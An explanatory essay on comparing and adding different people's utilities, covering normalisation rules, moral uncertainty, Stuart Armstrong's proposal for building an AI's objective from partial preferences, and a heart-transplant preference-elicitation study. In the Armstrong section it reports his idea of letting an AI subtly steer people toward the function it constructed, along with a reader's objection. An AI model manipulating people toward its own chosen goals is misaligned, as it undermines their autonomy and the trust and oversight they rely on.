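Person 2 is indifferent between B and C and between A and D, while person 1 prefers B to C and A to D, so the choice is between A and B. In a move from B to A, person 1 gains 0.9 of their units and person 2 loses one of theirs, so A has the higher total if person 1's unit counts for more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, of person 2's. The analyst cannot tell from the gambles whether it does. If the analyst writes person 1's utilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and leaves person 2's as they are, A has the higher total, 100 to 11.

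The zero makes no difference here, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises the total for every option equally. (It mattered for QALYs because treatments differ in how long the patient lives.)

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding people's utilities. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, but the theorem does not fix the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could give very little weight to someone with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, and still satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

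Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then adds them with equal weights. The utilities in the example are already on that scale, so A scores 1.0, B scores 1.1, C scores 1.0 and D scores 0, and the rule selects B.

### What the axioms require

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms when there are at least three people and five options. *Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting*, a page on a site that campaigns for voters to score candidates on a fixed scale, lists the axioms in fairly plain language.

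- If everyone is indifferent between all the options, so is society.
- Society is not indifferent in every case.
- If only one person cares about the outcome, society does not always go against that person.
- Exchanging the people's names changes nothing.
- Removing an option that is only a lottery over other options leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.
- Society's preferences vary continuously with people's preferences, in a technical sense.
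- A very weak form of monotonicity holds, which is the general idea that more support for an option should not count against it.

None of these axioms includes a scale from 0 to 1, but a simpler proof by Börgers and Choo shows where the scale comes from. They start by assuming that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. Under their first axiom, the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, so each person's weight can depend only on their own preferences. This rules out giving someone extra weight for being in a minority.

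The second axiom concerns redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. If people change their minds only about which lottery a redundant option is equivalent to, the trade-offs between people must stay the same. With enough options, a series of such changes can turn one set of preferences into another, so a person's weight cannot depend on what they prefer, and nobody can be given less weight for having bad taste. The third axiom requires everyone to be treated symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. The proof requires more than six times as many options as people, which Börgers and Choo consider reasonable for something like income tax codes.

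Relative utilitarianism fails the simplest version of the continuity axiom, so Dhillon and Mertens had to use a more intricate one. Suppose two people give three options the utilities 1, 0.5 + e, 0 and 0, 0.5 − 0.5e, 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5e and 1. The social ranking puts the middle option first for any e above zero, however small, but ranks all three equally when e is zero. Without any continuity axiom, Dhillon and Mertens's other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others share the same preferences.

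Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive relative utilitarianism from a single set of individual preferences, without considering what society would do if those preferences were different. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by the difference in utility on the 0–1 scale, which is a difference in the chance of that person's best outcome. Their impartiality axiom says that if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too.

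In the example, person 1 prefers A to C by 1 and person 2 prefers C to A by 1, so this axiom makes society indifferent between A and C. Society prefers B to C because B is better for person 1 and just as good for person 2. It must therefore prefer B to A. The argument is persuasive if the two preferences between A and C are equally strong, but whether they are is the point in dispute.

### An option that nobody would choose

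Now an option E becomes available, worth 0 to person 1 and −1 to person 2. E is worse than D for person 2 and no better for person 1, so there is no reason to choose it. But person 2's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to 0–1 halves every difference between them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
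| Total | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rule now selects A. Neither person has changed their mind about A or B.

This breaks the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that no reasonable voting rule can satisfy this condition together with a few others. Dhillon and Mertens keep weakened versions of his axioms and mainly drop the requirement to ignore how strongly people feel. They open with a quotation that explains why. To get evidence that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another prefers B to A, we have to look at how both people compare A and B with other things. Maskin makes the same objection to Arrow's condition in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Using a milder version of it, he arrives at the Borda count,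 which gives options points according to their rank on each ballot.

The defence is reasonable when we learn something about the people from the extra option. If E is a serious possibility, person 2 could suffer a further loss as large as the difference between B and A. But adding E doesn't change how person 2 feels about A and B, and person 2 loses out only because someone mentioned it. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the result by adding a dreadful one. An analyst can prevent this by fixing a broad set of options in advance and using it for every decision, though the result then depends on what the analyst includes.

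### Is everyone's best equally good?

The 0–1 rule also assumes that getting one's best option instead of one's worst matters equally for everyone. The philosopher James Griffin objected that it may not, because one person's best may be better than another's. The rule gives the same 0–1 range to someone choosing between two films and someone choosing between an operation and years of pain, if those are each person's best and worst options.

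In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman used the 0–1 rule to argue against the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out the argument in three steps. First, the rule is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied. Second, the rule is unfair. Third, a theory of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the rule needs a scale with a top and a bottom, because on an unbounded scale every option is infinitely far from both ends, which leaves nothing to compare.

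Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories of the good. The first step looks like the weak one, because several other rules can put preferences on a common scale.

Some economists go further and deny that anyone can compare utilities. Lionel Robbins argued in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on an ethical principle, not on scientific evidence. Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, rejects equal capacity even as an ethical principle, and finds the idea hard to make sense of. Economists who take this view can still recommend changes that everyone accepts. In the example, this would rule out C and D but leave no way of choosing between A and B.

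People who know each other well often agree about whose preference is stronger. Narens and Luce (1983) argue that it is probably a mistake to infer from this agreement that preferences can be compared between people. Two people can agree on a convention for settling disputes without having measured how strong their preferences are.

Karni and Weymark accept that their rule is an ethical judgement. They follow Robbins in treating people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not. This also answers an objection by the economist Amartya Sen, which Weymark later made precise. The objection is that utilities derived from gambles need not measure well-being, so adding them up need not give total well-being. These utilities are only one way of representing a person's preferences, because applying the same increasing but curved function to the expected utility of every gamble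 leaves the person's ranking of gambles unchanged.

The 0–1 rule is much easier to defend as a fairness convention than as a measurement of how much people care. It resembles giving every adult one vote, which nobody justifies by claiming that all voters care equally about the result. It also stops a person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. But defenders who appeal to fairness have to show that the rule is fairer than the alternatives.

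### Equal say and equal variance

Sen raised this problem in 1970, noting that other scales have "comparable symmetry", such as the unit-sum rule, which gives the worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. Person 1's utilities add up to 1.1 and person 2's to 2, so dividing by these sums gives A a total of 0.91 and B a total of 0.59. The rule selects A because it favours person 1, who cares mostly about one option, over person 2, who divides the same total between two.

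In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that the choice between such rules is not arbitrary. They propose judging each rule by whether it gives everyone an equal say, and conclude that the best rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.42 for person 1 and 0.50 for person 2. Dividing each person's utilities by their own standard deviation gives A a total of 2.38 and B 2.24, so this rule also selects A.

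Their first argument is geometrical. A person who gives every option the same utility has no influence on the total, and a person's influence grows as their utilities move further from such a flat list. If we treat the four utilities as coordinates, the ordinary distance to the nearest flat list is proportional to their standard deviation. On the 0–1 scale this distance is 0.84 for person 1 and 1 for person 2, so person 2 has more influence. To give both people equal influence, we must therefore scale their utilities to have equal variance.

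The conclusion depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest difference between two lists, the same argument leads to the 0–1 rule. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument leads to equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the ordinary measure is not obviously the right one, so they add a second argument, based on voting power.

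If a person is given a tiny amount of extra weight, and nothing is known about what the others want, the chance that this changes the group's choice between two options is proportional to the difference in the person's utilities for them. When the choice does change, the person gains that same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. Averaging the squares over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Equalising only the chance of changing the choice would lead to a different rule, based on the average difference in utility between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to count the size of the gain as well, and variance is the only measure that both arguments support.

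The table compares the rules on three lists of options. The figures are the totals for A and B, with the winner's first.

| Options | 0–1 rule | Unit-sum rule | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B (1.10 to 1.00) | A (0.91 to 0.59) | A (2.38 to 2.24) |
| With E added | A (1.50 to 1.10) | A (1.08 to 0.42) | A (2.55 to 1.59) |
| With a copy of A added | B (1.10 to 1.00) | B (0.55 to 0.48) | B (2.25 to 2.11) |

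The last row shows the main weakness of equal variance. Suppose someone splits A into two versions that differ only in the colour of the paperwork. Person 1's utilities are now 1, 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which are more spread out than before, so equal variance scales them down and the group switches from A to B. Only the 0–1 rule is unaffected, because copying an option never changes anyone's highest or lowest utility.

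Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, considers this kind of sensitivity a big worry in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He shows that irrelevant details can change the variance even when nobody adds copies by hand. Suppose an agent may face a decision after learning whether a document is in blue or black ink. If its plan can differ between the two cases, there are more possible plans, and most of the new ones do well in one case and badly in the other. With two equally likely colours and two equally common choices, the standard deviation falls by about 30%, and the variance rule stretches the utility by about 40% to compensate. The range stays the same because the best plan still does equally well in both cases, and the worst plan equally badly.

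An analyst could restore the original result by giving each of the two copies of A half the weight of an ordinary option. But someone then has to decide which options count as the same. The 0–1 rule avoids this decision but lets a single extreme option determine a person's whole scale.

### Weighing moral theories

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are mainly interested in applying these rules to moral theories instead of people. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true could score each option under every theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is true, and add the results. The theories' scores must first be put on a common scale, just as people's utilities must be before they are added.

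Average utilitarianism values a population by its average well-being, and total utilitarianism by its total. If the two are assumed to agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every real question about population, even if the chooser thinks it much less likely to be true, because the stakes it assigns grow with the number of people. If they are assumed to agree about worlds with some vast number of inhabitants instead, average utilitarianism almost always determines the answer.

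The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed applying the 0–1 rule to moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On the 0–1 scale, lying loses a full point on the second theory, while saving four people gains about 4 parts in 20 billion on the first. Under this rule, Sophie should therefore let her family die, even if her confidence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001%.

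Equal variance reduces the absolute theory's influence because that theory puts nearly every option at one of two extremes, which makes its variance large for its range. The utilitarian theory puts most options close together, so its variance is small and the rule stretches its scale.

Lockhart also wanted to rescale the theories separately for each decision, which can make a person's choices cyclical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with three theories, R, S and T.

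| | R (40% likely) | S (30%) | T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every rule of this kind gives each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other, so the person chooses the option favoured by theories with more total probability. The theories favouring B over A have a total probability of 70%, those favouring C over B have 70%, and those favouring A over C have 60%, so the person's pairwise choices form a cycle. Measuring the scales once, over all three options, avoids the cycle and gives expected scores of 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C.

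Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend a single scale based on all the choices a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each one is before the person knows anything about the world. This also allows a decision to matter more to one theory than to another. They concede that hardly anyone could calculate such a scale, and say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a practical method. A fixed scale also has a problem, which a reader raised in a discussion of Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). If a person fixes the scale while unsure how large the universe is, and later learns that it is larger than expected, then under that scale almost all of their effort should go to total utilitarianism.

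Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' case for equal say is stronger for groups of people than for theories, because people have a claim to fair treatment and it is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that a decision has low stakes, stretching its scale misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has anything to do with how theories really compare.

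### The reward for exaggerating

People, unlike theories, can also misreport their utilities. In the five-option example, the 0–1 rule selects A by 1.5 to 1.1. If Person 2 claims that A is as bad as E, their score for A falls from 0.5 to 0, and B wins by 1.1 to 1.0. In general, people gain by reporting 1 for every option they hope for and 0 for the rest, which turns a detailed scale into a yes/no vote.

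Equal variance discourages this lie. Moving A down to 0 makes person 2's utilities more spread out, so the rule shrinks them, and A still wins by 2.55 to 2.49. But if person 2 knows that the contest is between A and B, a better lie is to rate A worst, B best, and C, D and E exactly in the middle. The variance falls, so the rule stretches the scale, and B wins by 3.42 to 2.55.

This fits Armstrong's report that equal variance resists lying in some circumstances where a person does not know what the others want. He also notes that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one person decide every outcome will sometimes reward lying, and will sometimes depend on irrelevant options. The rules discussed here therefore work best when the analyst has evidence of people's utilities other than their own statements, or when each person knows little about how the others will answer.

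### One person's conflicting preferences

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a way to build an AI's objective that treats one person's conflicting preferences much like the preferences of different people. It starts from partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, describes these as simple statements that one thing is better than another, each attached to the mental model the person was using at the time. Examples are wanting to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged.

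The AI would collect these preferences and their strengths, partly by working out how the person would answer hypothetical questions, which have to be short because a long one could create a new preference. The AI would then group similar preferences and extend each group to all situations, so that the fear of a mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Finally, it would put the extended preferences on a common scale, weight them by strength and add them. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

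Armstrong expects summing the preferences to produce compromises where they conflict. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games. He wants the result to be a utility function because an AI that can modify itself is more likely to keep such a goal stable. He acknowledges that the AI would construct this function rather than discover it, since people have no complete and consistent set of preferences.

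Armstrong left open how to put the preferences on a common scale. Suppose the two rows in the first example are one person's wishes for an exciting job and for time with family. The AI would recommend B under the 0–1 rule and A under equal variance. In his earlier comparison of the rules, Armstrong found that the 0–1 rule had the best formal properties, but he worried that it invites extortion because the worst possible outcome affects the scale, as option E did.

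Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* restates most of these rules as measures of how much of their own utility a person would give up to move from one outcome to another. The rules differ in which two outcomes they use. The 0–1 rule uses the results of the worst and best possible decisions. Armstrong had long favoured measuring from a random decision to the best one, but random decisions include many that no sensible person would consider, and copying an option makes it more likely to be picked.

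He therefore suggested starting from a "random dictator", which picks one of the preferences at random and chooses the option that preference ranks highest. Copies of options no longer matter. But if one preference has a weight of 90% and another has 10%, the random dictator already chooses the first one's top option most of the time. Because the first preference has little left to gain, the rule stretches its scale and then multiplies it by the larger weight. If the two conflict over two options, the first counts 81 times as much as the second instead of nine times. Armstrong noticed this double counting and was not sure how serious it was.

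If a utility scale depends on what the AI can still change, it also depends on when the AI measures it. Suppose one preference is about something that will be almost completely settled tomorrow, and another is about something that will take ten years. Today the AI can make a large difference to both. In two days it will be able to make almost no difference to the first, so measuring the scale again then would greatly magnify the small differences that remain.

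Comparing scales is simpler for one person than for two, because we can ask the person to choose. If the person would choose B over A, one unit of the wish for an exciting job is worth less than 1.11 units of the wish for time with family. This choice is direct evidence of how the two scales compare, whereas no choice by person 1 shows how much person 2 cares. Armstrong's proposal allows the AI to use such trade-offs, and they seem a much better basis for the scale than any statistical rule. But people's answers are still sensitive to wording and starting points, as experiments on money and health have found. They are also least reliable for situations that nobody has experienced, where an AI would need them most.

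Extending preferences to new situations may be harder than finding a common scale. Armstrong first thought that standard machine learning could already do it. One reader replied that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet handle such cases, and assigned them to a separate part of the project, which works out what a person's concepts refer to. By 2022 he was concentrating on a closely related problem. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discusses how an AI could sensibly extend a learned concept to circumstances where the old examples no longer determine what the concept covers.

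Combining several people's constructed utilities again requires a way to compare people, and also a way to handle the preferences many people have about how others live, such as wanting them to adopt a particular religion. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong notes that the obvious method is to weight each person's utility by some measure of intensity and add them. A simple sum would count preferences about others' lives in the same way as people's preferences about their own. He has suggested removing preferences for harming others before adding, which requires someone to decide which preferences those are.

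A person may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that most people would say no if an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", even if they would have liked the outcome. He suggests involving people in the construction to make acceptance more likely. He also considered letting the AI subtly steer people towards the function it had built, provided the function was known to be safe. A reader objected that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less and resist it more.

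## Eliciting goals for heart transplant allocation

A person's trade-offs seem the best guide to how much weight each of their wishes should get, and decision analysts use them to score outcomes that differ in several ways. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used such trade-offs to decide what the American system for allocating donor hearts should aim for. They asked 26 people to choose between possible results for the whole system, fitted a utility function to the answers, and trained an allocation policy to maximise it. The new policy scores higher than current practice under almost any weights, but the study's headline figure, that current practice achieves 66% of what is possible, depends on an arbitrary choice of zero on the utility scale.

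### Adding up several attributes

An attribute is one feature of an outcome, such as a job's pay or a heart's travel distance. The additive model scores each attribute separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

u(x) = w₁ × u₁(x₁) + w₂ × u₂(x₂) + … + wₙ × uₙ(xₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. The weights add up to 1, so an outcome that is worst on every attribute scores 0 and one that is best on every attribute scores 1.

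The additive model assumes that attributes contribute independently. Suppose one gamble between jobs gives an even chance of high pay with a long holiday or low pay with a short one. Another gives an even chance of high pay with a short holiday or low pay with a long one. Each level of pay and each length of holiday has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the model gives both gambles the same score. Someone who wants to be sure of at least one good thing will prefer the second gamble, and no additive function can represent that preference.

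Analysts often find the weights by swing weighting, which follows the approach in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. The analyst describes an option that is worst on every attribute and asks which attribute the person would most like to move to its best level. This change, called a swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get the weights.

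Suppose pay ranges from £30,000 to £40,000 and holiday from 20 to 30 days. If the person rates the pay swing at 100 and the holiday swing at 50, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. If both scores rise in a straight line, £5,000 of pay is worth as much as ten days of holiday.

### A weight needs a range

Suppose the analyst adds jobs that pay up to £50,000. The pay swing is twice as large, so it is worth 200 points to the same person, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. In general, one unit of an attribute is worth its weight divided by its range, w/R. If the range doubles and the person's preferences stay the same, the weight must double relative to the others. An analyst who kept the old weights would conclude that ten days of holiday are worth £10,000 instead of £5,000.

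People who only rate how "important" pay is have no reason to make this adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) illustrates the result with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The buyer is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900, and the Accord is best on everything except price. Scoring the cheapest car 10 and the most expensive 0 makes a $200 difference span the whole price scale, although the buyer was thinking of prices from about $12,000 to $20,000.

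| Adjustment for the narrow price range | Weight of price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The middle row corresponds to 0.62 on an index where 1 means people adjust their weights fully and 0 means they don't adjust them at all. Even at that level, the buyer ends up with the Cavalier to save $200.

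Most people adjust less than that. In an early experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and Monat reports that changing the ranges made a negligible difference. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found too little adjustment with both methods it tested, with an average index of 0.34. The amount of adjustment also depends on how the question is asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods, and by Monat's account the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs between attributes.

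Monat's remedy is to keep importance ratings but let each person set the ends of the scale by naming an excellent price and a terrible one. He tried this with 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With swing weights, six came out preferring the Cavalier to the Saturn, which cost $100 more but matched its performance and had better fuel economy and style. With their own scales and importance ratings, nobody did. But Monat chose cases in which narrow ranges cause problems, and he treated a preference for the cheaper car as an error. His method also assumes that people have the ends of their own scales in mind when they rate importance, and those ends varied widely, with "terrible" prices running from $22,000 to $60,000.

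Choices have the opposite problem, because a wider range can change how much each unit matters to people. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* reports a laboratory experiment in which people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices. The average participant was willing to pay about 17% more after the experimenter added a seemingly irrelevant option. Trade-off questions therefore seem the best of these methods, though the analyst's choice of range can still affect the answers.

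### Which patient, or which results?

The current American rules for adult hearts sort patients into 68 tiers, based on blood type, distance from the donor and six levels of medical urgency. Waiting time decides the order within a tier. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes these rules, planned to replace the tiers with a composite score that adds up a patient's weighted attributes, as it did for lungs in March 2023.

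To help choose the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s. People compare two attributes at a time and say which matters more in prioritising a patient, and how much more (OPTN, 2024). If someone judges urgency three times as important as blood type, and blood type twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. When a person's ratios conflict, the method calculates compromise weights.

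*Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports the results of the exercise for hearts, which drew 702 responses. Respondents gave 37.4% of the weight to high urgency, 23.7% to being a child and 14.1% to being a prior living donor. They gave about 6% to good results after the transplant and about 3% to being very near the donor. Patients, the general public and three groups of professionals all ranked the seven factors in the same order.

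These are importance ratings, the kind of weight judgment that changes least when the range changes. The committee also built the rating scales separately from the weights. One commenter described a proposed scale for distance that gives full priority up to 500 nautical miles and then falls linearly to zero at 1,500. With a weight of 3 points out of 100, each 100 miles beyond 500 lowers a patient's score by 0.3 points. If the scale reached zero at 1,000 miles instead, the same weight would lower the score by 0.6 points per 100 miles. People who judged the importance of "a very nearby candidate" did not choose between these scales.

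The committee treated the weights as advice and planned to refine them with simulations before proposing a policy. The lung committee had already done this. It gave children 20% of the score because it found that a larger weight would hardly improve their access to transplants. The effect of a weight on patients therefore depends on who else is waiting and which organs become available, and people comparing two attributes cannot be expected to work that out.

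Zilberstein and colleagues object that questions about patients confuse means with ends. They ask people what the system should achieve, and leave it to a computer to find the policy that best achieves it. With the help of clinical experts, they chose six objectives:

- the average number of years of life a recipient gains compared with staying on the waiting list;
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year after joining the list;
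- the share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year;
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities;
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies;
- the average distance a heart travels, where less is better.

In one question, Option B offered 0.7 more life years per donor than Option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from distressed communities. The participant could choose A, B or "too close to call".

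### Finding six weights in about 40 questions

The study uses a linear model, which is additive and also assumes that each attribute's score rises in a straight line. Zilberstein and colleagues give a practical reason for this choice, proving that if the only assumption about people's utilities is that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

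Each question compares two profiles, which are lists of scores on the six objectives. The method scales every profile so that the squares of its scores add up to 1. No profile can then be better than another on every objective, so each question involves a trade-off. The scaling also makes a person's favourite profile proportional to their weights, so finding the weights also identifies that profile. For example, with two objectives and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the profile (0.8, 0.6) has a utility of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, while (1, 0) has a utility of 0.8.

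The first phase narrows down the weights.

1. The program starts with every set of six weights that are zero or more and add up to 1.
2. It finds a central point in this set, which at first gives each objective a weight of one sixth.
3. It constructs two profiles that are equally good under the central weights, and that differ in the direction in which the weights are least certain.
4. The person's answer cuts away the weights that would have led to a different answer. The program keeps weights that miss by 0.01 or less, to allow for small errors.
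5. The program repeats this for up to 30 questions, and stops early if the remaining weights are close enough together.

Suppose there are only two objectives, life years with weight w and survival with weight 1 − w. Profile A is better than profile B by 0.3 on life years and worse by 0.2 on survival. If someone chooses A, then 0.3 × w ≥ 0.2 × (1 − w), so the cut removes every value of w below 0.4.

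This phase can stall before the weights are precise enough, and it has no guarantee on how many questions it will take. The second phase works on profiles instead of weights and has such a guarantee.

1. The program lists millions of profiles, spaced closely enough that one of them is near any possible favourite.
2. It takes the profile that best matches the central weights as the leader, and eliminates every profile that could not beat the leader under any of the remaining weights.
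3. It draws a small random sample from the survivors and asks the person to compare them in pairs until it can put the sample in order.
4. The best profile in the sample becomes the new leader. The program eliminates all the profiles that must be worse, given the order of the sample, without asking about them.
5. It repeats the last two steps until few profiles remain, and finds the favourite among them with direct comparisons.

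If the person answers without errors, the estimated weights are within a straight-line distance of 0.05 from the true ones. The estimates can be used to score policies that nobody has thought of yet, whereas minimax regret usually gives a guarantee only for a particular list of options. The 0.05 guarantee weakens if people make mistakes. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.1 in each comparison, the estimated weights were up to about 0.35 from the true ones. A rival method that needed about as many questions did worse, which is one reason the team preferred its own.

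### How well the weights predict answers

The 26 participants each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten more, which the team used only for testing. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding those where participants said the choice was too close to call.

Agreement rises to 83.3% if a wrong prediction counts as correct when the fitted utilities are within 0.05 of each other, and to 91.2% if they are within 0.1. But 0.1 is a generous margin, because the new policy beats current practice by only 0.133. Agreement without any tolerance may also be better than it looks, since people often contradict their own earlier choices and 80% could be close to the best any model can do. The study did not repeat any questions, so it cannot separate people's errors from the model's.

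Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues had three language models predict the test answers from these explanations and the earlier answers.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear prediction | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear model for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6–77.7% |

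No language model did better than the linear model. The team takes this as support for the linear form, but the evidence is weak. Thirteen people answered 130 test questions in total, so the gap between the linear model and the next-best model is four answers. Two of the three language models were also small. These models could not extract anything more from the explanations, but that doesn't show that people's preferences are linear.

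Some preferences are probably not additive. Someone who cares about fairness may want patients from distressed communities to get transplants at the same rate as everyone else. For that person, a rate of 60% for these patients is a success if the overall rate is 60% and a failure if it is 80%. The value of one attribute then depends on the level of another, which the additive model rules out.

### What the weights mean in practice

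The average weights can only be interpreted alongside the range of each objective. The last column of the table shows the value of one life year divided by the value of one unit of each objective.

| Objective | Range | Mean weight | Worth as much as one more life year per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 1 year |
| Survival on the waiting list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 4 points |
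| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 13 points |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 15 points |
| Distance travelled | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 540 miles |

To find a policy that maximises this utility, the team used records from January to March 2019 to calculate the best possible allocation, knowing in advance which patients and hearts would arrive. It then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. When a heart arrives, the policy ranks patients by their predicted gain in life years plus a correction from the network. In a simulation of the remaining nine months of 2019, the team compared the policy with current practice and with a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain.

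| | Current practice | Greedy rule | New policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
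| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The new policy is better than current practice on everything except distance, so the weights hardly affect which scores higher. Current practice would score higher only if distance had more than half of the total weight, assuming the other five weights stayed in the same proportion to each other.

About nine tenths of the gain in utility comes from life years. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight, but it barely differs between the policies, so it has almost no effect on the comparison. The greedy rule achieves most of the improvement without using any of the participants' answers. The elicited weights matter mainly for the last increase, from 0.430 to 0.441, where the new policy gives up a little life expectancy for more transplants among disadvantaged patients.

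The estimated gain in life years may be too high. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation relies on survival models to estimate it. The new policy and the greedy rule choose patients whose predicted gain is high, and apparently the same models are then used to calculate the life years in the results. If the models are too optimistic about a patient, these policies are more likely to choose that patient, and the error then counts as life years gained. Current practice does not use the predictions, so it gets no such advantage. The team also fitted the models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the months of the test.

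### The ratio of 0.66

Zilberstein and colleagues summarise their results with a competitive ratio, which is a policy's utility divided by the utility with perfect hindsight. This is 0.308/0.466 = 0.66 for current practice and 0.441/0.466 = 0.95 for the new policy. Researchers often use such ratios for quantities with a natural zero, such as the number of patients matched. A utility scale has no natural zero, so adding 1 to every utility leaves every choice between policies unchanged but raises the ratio for current practice to 1.308/1.466 = 0.89.

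The zero point in this study is a set of round numbers. A policy scores 0 for survival if 50% of patients without a transplant survive a year, which is far worse than under any policy in the table. Every policy therefore gets about 0.21 from survival. If the survival scale had started at 80%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every utility would be 0.168 lower and the ratio for current practice would be 0.47.

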